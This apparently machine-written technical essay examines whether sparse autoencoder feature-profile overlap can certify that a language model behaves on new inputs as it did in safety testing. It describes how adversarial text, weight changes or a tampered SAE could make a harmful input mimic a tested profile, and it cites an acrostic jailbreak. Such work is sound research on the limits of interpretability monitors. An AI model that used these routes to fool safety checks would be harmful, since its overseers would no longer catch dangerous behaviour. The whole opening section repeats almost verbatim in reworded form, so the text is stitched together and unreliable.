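# Inputs that match a tested sparse autoencoder feature profile but change a model's behavior

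## How SAE feature profiles are used to compare inputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a large language model to read the model's internal state as a short list of active features. Many features have plain English labels, such as "musical instruments" or "political leaders". Two inputs look alike on these lists if they activate nearly the same features. A model can still do something nobody saw in testing when a new input activates the same features as tested inputs, so developers who use this similarity as a shortcut for safety testing might wrongly conclude that the model will behave as it did before. The risk is greatest when a person or a training process has been working to make the active features look familiar.

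### From text to features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation or hidden state. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, this vector has 3,584 entries. Later layers use the activation and add to it, and the model predicts the next token from what it has computed at the final position.

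A single entry in the vector seldom means anything by itself, because models store more features than they have dimensions (superposition) and the feature directions partly overlap. An SAE re-describes the vector in a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Its encoder computes

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

and its decoder computes

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is the activation, W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, b_enc is a vector of offsets, and φ is a function that sets most of the results to zero, giving the code z. The decoder multiplies each active entry of z by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, then adds the results and another offset, b_dec. The sum ĥ approximates h, and the difference between them is the reconstruction error. Researchers train the SAE on recorded activations so that ĥ is close to h with few active features. The model itself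 runs without the SAE and does not use z.

The choice of φ determines which features count as active. ReLU keeps every positive value and sets the rest to zero, so sparsity has to come from a penalty during training. TopK keeps the k largest values. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes JumpReLU as zeroing any value below a threshold learned for each feature. This choice affects comparisons between inputs because under TopK every input has the same number of active features, so a feature can become inactive just because others grew stronger. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a feature is active depends only on its own value, and the number of active features varies between inputs.

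The number of active features varies even more between SAEs. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU SAEs to study spatial reasoning. The average number of active features (L0) in these SAEs was between 219 and 301 out of 114,688. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) chose JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 10 to 20 out of 16,384.

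### What goes into a feature profile

A feature profile is the set of features active on an input, with or without their strengths. This definition leaves several choices open, and each can change which inputs look alike.

Two inputs' feature profiles can match well at one layer and poorly at another. Karne compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases across all 62 layers of Google's Gemma-3-27B and found that the shared part of the profile was largest in the lower-middle layers and shrank towards the output.

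Token position matters at least as much. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) appended "The previous sentence is about" so that the final activation would carry the content of the whole sentence, then read the profile at the last position. Another option is to pool over positions by averaging feature strengths or taking their maximum. When Karne tried this, maximum pooling drove nearly all overlaps close to 1, averaging gave erratic results from layer to layer, and only the last token cleanly separated related texts from unrelated ones.

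A profile read at only one position can miss relevant features, though. In a study on their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, using features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. The features for the planned rhyme word were active only at the line break, and changing them at any other token had no effect on the rhyme. A profile read at the last word of a line, rather than at the line break, would have missed the plan.

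A profile that records only which features are active also discards how strongly they are active. Karne measured feature strength at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B and found that the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, but 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs, where a small change in the activation could switch them off. Discarding strength can matter for safety. The Transformer Circuits Thread study analyzed a jailbreak whose prompt spelled out a dangerous word through the initials of other words. Once the model had written the word, two features apparently related to harmful requests or refusal were active, but at only about 30% and 10% of their level on the plain request, which the model refused. A profile without activation levels would list both features as present, even though the model went on to comply for a sentence.

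Comparing feature strengths alone is not enough either. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares profiles of original and altered prompts, points out that responses of similar size can involve different features.

A feature profile is specific to the SAE that produced it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained two SAEs independently on the same data and matched their features by the similarity of their encoder and decoder vectors. Only 42% of features had a proper counterpart in the other SAE. Two inputs with nearly identical profiles under one SAE may have less similar profiles under another SAE for the same model.

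### Measuring overlap

Li and colleagues used the overlap ratio. Take the k most active features on each of two inputs, call these sets A and B, and divide the number they share by k:

r = |A ∩ B| / k.

They set k to the number of features active on the input they were trying to match. Karne used the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union (IoU), which divides the features active on both inputs by those active on either:

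J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

For sets of equal size the two are interchangeable. If A and B each hold k features and share rk of them, their union holds 2k − rk, so

J = r / (2 − r), and in reverse r = 2J / (1 + J).

An overlap ratio of 0.70 corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.54. With k = 20, for example, the two inputs share 14 of 26 distinct features. Anyone comparing thresholds across papers needs this conversion because the same pair of inputs scores lower on the Jaccard index.

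The table shows averages that Karne measured on 300 sentences. The right-hand column converts them by assuming that all the sets are the same size, which is only roughly true for JumpReLU.

| Pair of texts | Mean Jaccard index | Approximate overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian sentence in Latin and in Cyrillic script | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| The same sentence in Serbian and in Russian | 0.50 | 0.67 |
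| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 0.23 |

A threshold of r = 0.70 would accept the average English paraphrase and reject the average translation. The same threshold would not work for Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs. Karne found that on this model, even the same Serbian sentence written in two scripts averaged only 0.48 on the Jaccard index, below the 0.54 required to meet the threshold.

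### The overlap test as an argument

An overlap test is a rule that treats a new input as processed like tested ones if its profile overlaps theirs by more than a set threshold. Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Testers checked the model's behavior on a set of inputs and recorded the profiles. (Observation)
2. The new input's profile overlaps a tested profile by more than the threshold. (Measurement)
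3. So the model is processing the new input in the same way. (Assumption)
4. So the behavior seen in testing carries over to the new input. (Assumption)

Part of the overlap test's appeal is that it needs only the list of active features, not their labels. Another language model usually generates the labels from the texts that activate each feature most, and they can be misleading. At layer 53, features that Karne had selected for their content labels failed to activate on the same content in Serbian 30.1% of the time, compared with 7.3% for an English paraphrase.

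Researchers already make inferences much like step 3. The Transformer Circuits Thread study used intersection over union to compare the features active on paragraphs with those active on their French and Chinese translations. The researchers reasoned that if the same features activate on translations but not on unrelated texts, the model must represent the translations in a format common to the languages. Conversely, An and colleagues took a feature overlap of only 12–18% between three families of spatial task as a sign that the model handles the tasks largely separately.

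Both studies also contain evidence that a feature can be active without being used. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in three languages. Of 27 features in the parts of the circuit that the researchers regarded as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three attribution graphs, which map the features that most influenced the answer. An and colleagues similarly found substantially lower overlap across English, Chinese and Arabic when they ranked features by causal contribution instead of by how often they were active. Nobody in either study was trying to fool the measurement. I don't think this evidence makes step 3 unreasonable, but a shared profile is much better evidence of what the model represents than of how it uses that representation.

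## How SAE feature profiles are used to compare inputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a large language model to read the model's internal state as a short list of active features. Many features have plain-English labels, such as "musical instruments" or "political leaders". In safety testing, developers might use these lists to predict how a model will behave on a new input, by checking whether the input activates nearly the same features as inputs they have already tested. Even when the features match, the model can do something nobody saw in testing. This is most worrying when a person or a training process has been working to make the features look familiar.

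### From text to features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the activation or hidden state, for each token position. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, this vector has 3,584 entries. Later layers take the activation as input and add to it, and the model predicts the next token from what it has computed at the final position.

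A single entry in the vector seldom means anything by itself, because models store more features than they have dimensions (superposition) and the feature directions partly overlap. An SAE re-describes the vector in a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Its encoder computes

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

and its decoder computes

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is the activation, W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, b_enc is a vector of offsets, and φ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The output of φ is the code z. The decoder multiplies each active entry of z by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, then adds up the results and an offset b_dec. The sum ĥ approximates h, and the difference between them is the reconstruction error. Researchers train the SAE on recorded activations so that ĥ comes close to h with few active features.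 The model itself does not use the SAE or z when it runs.

The choice of φ decides which features count as active. ReLU keeps every positive value and sets the rest to zero, so sparsity has to come from a penalty during training. TopK keeps the k largest values. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes JumpReLU as having a learned threshold for each feature and zeroing any value below it. This choice affects comparisons between inputs because TopK gives every input the same number of active features, so a feature can drop out just because others grew stronger. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, each feature switches on or off by its own value, and the number of active features varies between inputs.

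The number of active features varies even more between SAEs. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU SAEs to study spatial reasoning. The average number of active features (L0) in these SAEs was between 219 and 301 out of 114,688. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) chose JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of only 10 to 20 out of 16,384.

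### What goes into a feature profile

A feature profile is the set of features active on an input, with or without their strengths. Building a profile involves several choices, and each can change which inputs look alike.

Two inputs can have similar feature profiles at one layer and different ones at another. Karne compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases across all 62 layers of Google's Gemma-3-27B and found that the shared part of the profile was largest in the lower-middle layers and shrank towards the output.

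The profile also depends on which token positions are used. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) read it at the last position, after appending the words "The previous sentence is about" to draw out the sentence's content. Another option is to pool over positions by averaging or taking the maximum. When Karne tried this, maximum pooling pushed overlaps close to 1, averaging gave erratic results from layer to layer, and only the last token cleanly separated related texts from unrelated ones.

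However, a profile read at one position can miss features that are active only at another. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined how the model writes rhyming couplets, using features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. In the poem they analyzed, the features for the planned rhyme word were active only at the line break, so a profile read at any other token would have missed them. Intervening on those features at other tokens also had no effect on the rhyme.

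A profile that records only which features are active also discards how active they are. At layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, Karne found that the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, but 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs, where a small change in the activation could switch them off. Activation strength can matter for safety. In one jailbreak analyzed in the Transformer Circuits Thread study, the prompt spelled out a dangerous word through the initials of other words. Once the model had written the word, two features apparently related to harmful requests or refusals were active, but at only about 30% and 10% of their level on the plain request, which the model refused. A profile without strengths would list both features as present, even though the model went on to comply for a sentence.

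Comparing feature strengths alone is not enough either. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares the active features of original and altered prompts, points out that responses of similar size can involve different features.

A profile also depends on the SAE used to produce it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) paired features from two independently trained SAEs by the similarity of their encoder and decoder vectors, and found that only 42% had a proper counterpart in the other SAE. Two inputs with nearly identical profiles under one SAE may have less similar profiles under another, even though the model is unchanged.

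### Measuring overlap

Li and colleagues used the overlap ratio. Take the k most active features on each of two inputs, call these sets A and B, and divide the number they share by k:

r = |A ∩ B| / k.

They set k to the number of features active on the input they were trying to match. Karne used the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union (IoU), which divides the features active on both inputs by those active on either:

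J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

For sets of equal size the two are interchangeable. If A and B each hold k features and share rk of them, their union holds 2k − rk, so

J = r / (2 − r), and in reverse r = 2J / (1 + J).

An overlap ratio of 0.70 corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.54. For example, with k = 20, the two inputs share 14 of the 26 distinct features between them. Comparing thresholds across papers that use different measures requires this conversion, because a partly matching pair always scores lower on the Jaccard index than on the overlap ratio.

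Karne's averages over 300 sentences give a sense of scale. The right-hand column converts them by assuming that all the sets are the same size, which is only roughly true for JumpReLU.

| Pair of texts | Mean Jaccard index | Approximate overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian sentence in Latin and in Cyrillic script | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| The same sentence in Serbian and in Russian | 0.50 | 0.67 |
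| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 0.23 |

A threshold of r = 0.70 would accept the average English paraphrase and reject the average translation. It would not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs. There, Karne found that even the same Serbian sentence written in two scripts had an average Jaccard index of only 0.48, below the 0.54 needed to meet the threshold.

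### The overlap test as an argument

An overlap test is a rule that treats a new input as processed like tested ones if its profile overlaps theirs by more than a set threshold. Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Testers checked the model's behavior on a set of inputs and recorded the profiles. (Observation)
2. The new input's profile overlaps a tested profile by more than the threshold. (Measurement)
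3. So the model is processing the new input in the same way. (Assumption)
4. So the behavior seen in testing carries over to the new input. (Assumption)

Comparing feature profiles doesn't depend on feature labels, which is part of its appeal. Another language model usually writes the labels after reading the texts that activate a feature most, and they can mislead. In Karne's experiment, features at layer 53 with content labels failed to fire on the same content 30.1% of the time when it was in Serbian, compared with 7.3% when it was paraphrased in English.

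Researchers already make inferences much like step 3. The Transformer Circuits Thread study used intersection over union to compare the features active on paragraphs with those active on their French and Chinese translations. The study's premise was that if the same features activate on translations but not on unrelated texts, the model must represent the translations in a format common to the languages. An and colleagues found that features overlapped by only 12–18% between three families of spatial task, and took this as a sign that the model handles the tasks with largely distinct sets of features.

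Both studies also contain evidence that a feature can be active without having much effect on the model's output. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the same question about the opposite of "small" in three languages. Of 27 features in the parts of the circuit that the researchers regarded as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three attribution graphs, which map the features that influenced the answer. An and colleagues found a similar pattern across English, Chinese and Arabic. The overlap was substantially lower when they ranked features by causal contribution instead of by how often they were active. Neither study used inputs designed to produce a misleading match. A shared profile is decent evidence of what the model represents, but weaker evidence of how it uses that information.

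Step 4 has better support, provided that researchers identify the processing by its causal role. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer correctly on inputs unlike those they had started from. They located variables inside the model that drive its behavior on a task, then made predictions either by checking whether the model had computed those variables on the new input or by using the variables' values. On unfamiliar inputs, this worked better than predicting from features chosen without regard to causal role. Knowing how a model processes an input can therefore help predict its behavior, but an overlap score does not provide that knowledge because it counts every active feature equally, whatever its effect.

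### Feature activity in safety arguments

A 2024 essay by Roger Grosse on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is the closest thing to an overlap test in a developer's published safety thinking. It sketches three possible safety cases for models at ASL-4, a high risk level on Anthropic's scale. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a given environment. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post introducing the essay, says that the essay is not official policy and that, by the essay's own account, none of the sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage by the model.

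One of the three rests on interpretability. Developers would look for "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one if these activated more than a handful of times in deployment. This rule checks single features for signs of danger, whereas an overlap test would clear an input because its profile is familiar. A forum reply to Goldowsky-Dill about the sketch, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, came closer to comparing profiles. It suggested that the criterion might involve combinations, for instance that the harmful-intent feature is active while features attributing the thought to a fictional character are not.

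Both kinds of rule share a weakness because, as Goldowsky-Dill observed, every proposed way of finding such features relies on the hope that they will transfer from the material where developers found them to real deployment. He thought developers could gather enough evidence to make transfer likely, but would find it difficult to become highly confident of it. When Anthropic released a pilot report on misalignment risk in 2025, it said it had previously published sketches of such arguments but had never prepared a complete case. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the broader idea that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

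### Two meanings of changed behavior

A mimicking input has a feature profile similar to a tested one, but the model behaves differently on it than one would predict from the test. "Differently" can mean two things, which require different checks.

The output may differ from what the tested input produced. Suppose a model refused every request in a test set of dangerous questions, but then answers a new request with nearly the same profile as one of them. Anyone comparing the two outputs can see that the model did not refuse as predicted.

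Alternatively, the output may be the same as in testing but wrong for the new input. Suppose the tested inputs were harmless cooking questions, which the model answered helpfully. A disguised request for something dangerous produces the profile of a cooking question, and the model answers that helpfully too. Steps 3 and 4 may both hold: the model processed the request like a cooking question, and its behavior carried over. But testers approved helpful answers to cooking questions, not to dangerous requests. Someone has to judge the answer against the new request to catch this failure, because comparing the old and new outputs won't reveal it.

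### What an optimizer can change

Li and colleagues borrow a distinction between co-operative settings, where the person supplying an explanation and the person relying on it want the same thing, and adversarial settings, where their goals conflict. In an adversarial setting it matters what the other side controls. Writing x for the input and θ for the model's weights, the encoder equation becomes

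z = φ(W_enc h(x; θ) + b_enc),

and there are three things in it that someone could optimize to get a familiar z.

The input x is the easiest target because an attacker only needs to choose the text. Li and colleagues changed one token at a time and could nearly double a prompt's feature overlap with an unrelated prompt. Such attacks leave the test records intact and exploit the fact that a model can process two inputs differently even when their feature profiles are similar.

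Deliberate tampering can change the model's weights θ, and so can ordinary training that happens to reward certain internal states. The tested profiles may then no longer describe the model, in which case even step 1 needs redoing. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's essay *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* includes the precaution that developers should avoid training objectives that use the features on which the safety case depends.

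The remaining target is the SAE's parameters, W_enc and b_enc. Whoever trains or supplies the SAE can use them to alter the profile without changing the input, the model or the model's behavior. The fault is then entirely in the measurement at step 2.

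## The mathematics of matching and shifting a feature profile

An overlap test compares codes, but the model computes its output from activations. With e for the reconstruction error, each activation splits into two parts:

h = ĥ + e.

The decoder computes ĥ from the code z alone, so two inputs with identical codes, strengths included, have the same ĥ. Subtracting one activation from the other leaves

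h₁ − h₂ = e₁ − e₂.

If the model's outputs differ, the cause must lie in the reconstruction error at that position, in other token positions or in other layers. When only the sets of active features match, the strengths can differ as well, and the difference becomes

h₁ − h₂ = W_dec(z₁ − z₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

### A perfect match with different outputs

For example, suppose a model has three-dimensional activations and its output depends only on the sign of coordinate 3. It answers if the sign is positive and refuses if it is negative. An SAE with two features reads coordinates 1 and 2.

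| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (2, 1, 0.5) | (2, 1, −0.5) |
| Code z | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Reconstruction ĥ | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Error e | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, −0.5) |
| Output | answers | refuses |

The overlap ratio and the Jaccard index are both 1, but the outputs are opposite. The error accounts for less than 5% of each activation's squared length, so this SAE would score well on reconstruction even though it omits the only number that determines the output.

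Feeding the model ĥ in place of h removes the difference, because coordinate 3 is then 0 for both inputs. Some defenses run the model on reconstructions for this reason. But the model then has to treat A and B alike, even if it should refuse one of them.

### How much room a match leaves

The toy SAE misses one direction out of three. A real SAE has several times more features than the activation has dimensions, so it might seem to leave nothing unread. On any one input, though, only the active features pin down exact values. Fixing the strengths of k active features imposes k linear equations on h, one for each feature i:

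w_i · h + b_i = z_i.

Here w_i is the feature's row of W_enc and b_i is its entry in b_enc. An inactive feature j adds only an inequality, since w_j · h + b_j must stay below that feature's threshold. If h has d dimensions and the equations are independent, h can move in d − k dimensions without changing any active strength. If the move is too small to switch on an inactive feature, the code stays the same and e changes by the same vector as h.

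Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a large open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One of them reads layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions (*Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, 2024). Neuronpedia's statistics page for this SAE, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists 16,384 features and an L0 of 80.47. With 80 active features, an exact match imposes 80 equations and 16,304 inequalities, which leaves 2,224 of the 2,304 dimensions free. Matching only the active set imposes no equations, so h can move in every dimension.

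This count doesn't measure how far h can move. If many inactive features sit just below their thresholds, the 16,304 inequalities could confine h to a small region. Measurements on ordinary text give some sense of how large e gets in practice. Neuronpedia lists an average length of 149 for the activations and 138 for the reconstructions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. By the law of cosines, a typical error is then about 58 long, nearly 40% of the activation's length.

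Leaving out that much raises the model's average next-token loss only slightly on ordinary text. The loss rises from 2.94 to 3.05 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and to 12.44 when the activation is removed altogether. This is reassuring about typical inputs, but it is much weaker evidence about an input somebody chose because the model's behavior on it depends on e.

### Whether text can reach the free directions

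In the dimension count, h can be set to any vector, but someone who can only type text has far less choice. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares the two in bits. Setting an activation of 512 numbers at 16 bits each is a choice of 8,192 bits, whereas picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 is a choice of about 16.

The gap is wider for Gemma 2 2B. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) gives its vocabulary as about 256,000 tokens, or 18 bits per token, while one activation holds 36,864 bits at the same precision. A prompt would have to be about 2,050 tokens long for the number of possible prompts to match the number of possible values of a single activation. Even then, those prompts might not produce the activations an attacker wants. Most activations that share a given code probably cannot be produced by any prompt,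 so the 2,224 free dimensions are an upper limit on an attacker's freedom and a poor guide to what text can achieve.

Fort also measured how much weaker an attack is when it can only change text. By directly changing the activations of one token at the start of the model, he could control up to about 100 tokens of output. Swapping input tokens also worked, but in a model with 70 million parameters it took about eight attack tokens to control one output token. The activation attack needed only about 1/24 of a token for the same control, so the text attack was roughly 200 times weaker per token.

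Some systems also lack this restriction. Fort points to models that insert images, or documents retrieved from a database, directly as activations. An outsider who supplies the image or controls the database can choose from a range that is much closer to continuous.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that the SAE's error, e, has a good deal of structure. Its freedom therefore matters more than it would if e were just noise. They tried to predict the error from the activation using only linear functions, on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

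A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the SAE's error, depending on the SAE. For the error vector itself, linear prediction explained 15% to 72% of the variance, or about half overall. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues called the predictable half linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Linear error seems to include features that the SAE has not learned yet, and it shrinks as SAEs get wider. Nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the number of features grew by orders of magnitude at a fixed L0. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the linear error, and its features were harder to interpret. A better encoding procedure cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.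 If those trends continue, building wider SAEs of the same kind won't eliminate e.

Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions, since adding either one back to the reconstruction recovered lost prediction quality roughly in proportion to its size. Engels and colleagues also describe earlier work in which substituting an SAE's reconstruction hurt the model more than a random change of the same size did. Later researchers found that this difference disappeared when they instead compared the reconstruction with a change along the line between two real activations. An SAE's error therefore does about as much damage as moving partway towards a different input, which is evidence that e is not harmless.

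One might hope to rescue the overlap test through the predictability of the error. If e follows from the activation, perhaps inputs with the same code must have similar errors. They need not, because the prediction uses all of h, including the part the code leaves out. With B for the matrix that does the predicting, the predicted errors of two inputs with identical codes differ by

B(h₁ − h₂) = B(e₁ − e₂),

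which can be as large as the free directions allow.

Training an SAE on a narrower range of text reduces the error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models using only medical questions and answers, about 195,000 of them. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and the remaining error was more purely nonlinear. This would help a developer whose model only sees medical questions. I expect it to help less against an attacker, who can send text unlike anything in the SAE's training data. Even the general-purpose SAEs do worse on some kinds of text. Of the collections that Lieberum and colleagues tried, reconstruction hurt the model's predictions most on multilingual parliamentary proceedings, probably because the training text was mostly English.

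Even an SAE with no error at all would leave a problem, because perfect reconstruction does not determine which features are active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction, v. Choose a direction u at right angles to v, and give the SAE two features, one tilted from v towards u and the other tilted equally far the opposite way:

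cos α · v + sin α · u and cos α · v − sin α · u.

When these features are active in equal amounts, their sideways parts cancel and they reconstruct v exactly. A second SAE can do the same with another perpendicular direction, u′. Both SAEs then have zero error. But if the tilt α is 80°, the active features of one have a dot product of only 0.03 with those of the other, so they are nearly perpendicular. In each SAE, the active features point mostly in a direction in which the activation doesn't vary.

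The same thing can happen with trained SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated artificial data from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of SAE on it. Three of them, including JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good, but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%, but in a harder setting it recovered only 43% and the others 7–9%. Unless an SAE is identifiable, meaning the data allow only one set of features, a good reconstruction score is poor evidence that matching profiles reflect matching computations.

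### Distinct states with the same profile

The activation still contains the information that a profile loses. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The result covers standard language models with smooth components, random starting weights and ordinary gradient-descent training.

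In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of being in the set where the activations match. Gradient descent doesn't move them into that set either, because its steps cannot map a region with volume to a set without any.

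They also looked for collisions in real models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found none at any layer. They then appended each token in the vocabulary to the ten prompts with the closest activations, and found no collisions among the resulting pairs, over 343 billion per model. Their algorithm could recover a prompt exactly from the activations at all its positions. Someone can still build a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, the vector that represents a token at the model's input.

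Different activations can still be close, however. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest pair of prompts was only 0.129 apart.

Profiles have no such guarantee, and a counting argument shows that they must collide. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features, so there are 2^16,384 possible sets of active features. With about 256,000 possible tokens at each position, there are more 912-token prompts than sets, so some of these prompts must share the same active set at the last position, although their activations differ. For a TopK SAE of the same size with k = 80, only 2^725 sets are possible, and collisions are certain for prompts of 41 tokens or more. Most of the prompts in this count are gibberish, and the argument provides no way to find a colliding pair and no reason to think that the model behaves differently on the two. It does show that real token sequences can have identical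 active sets, which the dimension count alone could not show.

Matching the full state would be a different matter. Let H be the matrix of activations at one layer, with a row for every token position. These activations have to come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Everything that later layers compute depends on the prompt only through H, so the model's probabilities for the next token are some fixed function G(H). If two prompts have the same H, then

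G(H₁) = G(H₂),

and the model must make the same prediction.

A profile does not meet this condition. For a prompt of 100 tokens, H in Gemma 2 2B contains 230,400 numbers, while a profile at the last position fixes about 80 combinations of them. Where the SAE is attached also matters. Lieberum and colleagues trained some of their SAEs on the output of a single attention or MLP block, which are components within a layer, instead of on the residual stream. Even a perfect match on that output would not determine what other layers contribute.

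Equal H guarantees only the same next-token prediction. To predict the token after that, the model runs the new token through its lower layers, which draw on lower-layer activations that H does not include. The injectivity result resolves this problem because two prompts with the same H are almost surely the same prompt, but this also makes the exact test useless. A useful test has to accept inputs whose states differ somewhat, so it needs some other assurance that G does not change much between them.

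### Why small shifts change the profile

Conversely, the profile can change even when the activation barely moves. In the toy model, the activations (2, 0.01, 0.5) and (2, −0.01, 0.5) are only 0.02 apart, and the model gives the same answer on both. With an activation threshold of zero, however, the second feature is active on one and inactive on the other. The Jaccard index of the two profiles is 0.5, which would fail the 0.54 threshold from the previous section.

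For any feature with a threshold, the distance to a flip is easy to calculate. If the encoder computes p_i = w_i · h + b_i and the feature's threshold is τ_i, the shortest shift in h that brings the feature to its threshold has length

|p_i − τ_i| / ‖w_i‖.

Under JumpReLU, a feature's strength jumps from zero to its threshold when it switches on, so profiles that record strengths also jump. Under TopK, the fragile features are those ranked close to k.

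Karne found that 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds, which suggests how often this might matter. With 10 to 20 features active at a time, that is one or two fragile features per input, plus any inactive features just below their thresholds. Two features can be enough to change whether two inputs count as a match. If the inputs share 13 of their 20 active features, the overlap ratio is 0.65. Replacing two unshared features with shared ones raises it to 0.75, above a match threshold of 0.70.

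Someone who could set the activation directly could go much further. Turning off 80 active features and turning on 80 others means choosing 160 values of p_i, which gives 160 linear equations in 2,304 dimensions. If the equations are independent, they always have a solution and leave 2,144 dimensions free. An attacker could use these to preserve the directions that determine the model's behavior. But a shift that large may also switch on other features, and the attacker would still have to find text that produces it.

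Some of the instability comes from the features themselves. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, analyze the ideal sparse code that a standard SAE tries to approximate. For a given activation, this is the code z that minimizes

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of D are the feature directions, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths and λ sets the price of using them. How sharply this code responds to a change in h depends on the geometry of D. It becomes unstable when the active directions are close to parallel, and when inactive directions overlap strongly with active ones.

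For example, two features might have directions 2° apart. If h lies exactly along one of these directions, the ideal code uses only that feature. Two activations of length 1, one along each direction, are only 0.035 apart but share no active features. With a small penalty, their codes are about 40 times as far apart as the activations.

Such near-duplicates exist in trained SAEs. When Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, the most similar pair of features had a cosine similarity of 1.000 to three decimal places. They propose a design that keeps feature directions further apart. At an L0 of about 32, it lowered this maximum to 0.585, but the share of variance explained fell from 0.505 to 0.199. This helps an overlap test by making features less likely to be interchangeable, but hurts it by leaving much more of the activation in e.

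Their argument is limited as evidence about profiles because the theory describes the ideal code, which a real SAE only approximates with one matrix multiplication and a simple cutoff. With ReLU, feature strengths cannot jump, though features can still switch on and off. The main experiments measured similar directions and features that never activate. They did not test how often a small change in an activation switches features on or off.

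### How small nudges add up

A feature can also cross its threshold without anyone pushing it directly. Superposition forces feature directions to overlap, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others. If h is a sum of feature directions v_i with strengths a_i, and each direction has length 1, then reading feature j gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature's own strength and the second is interference.

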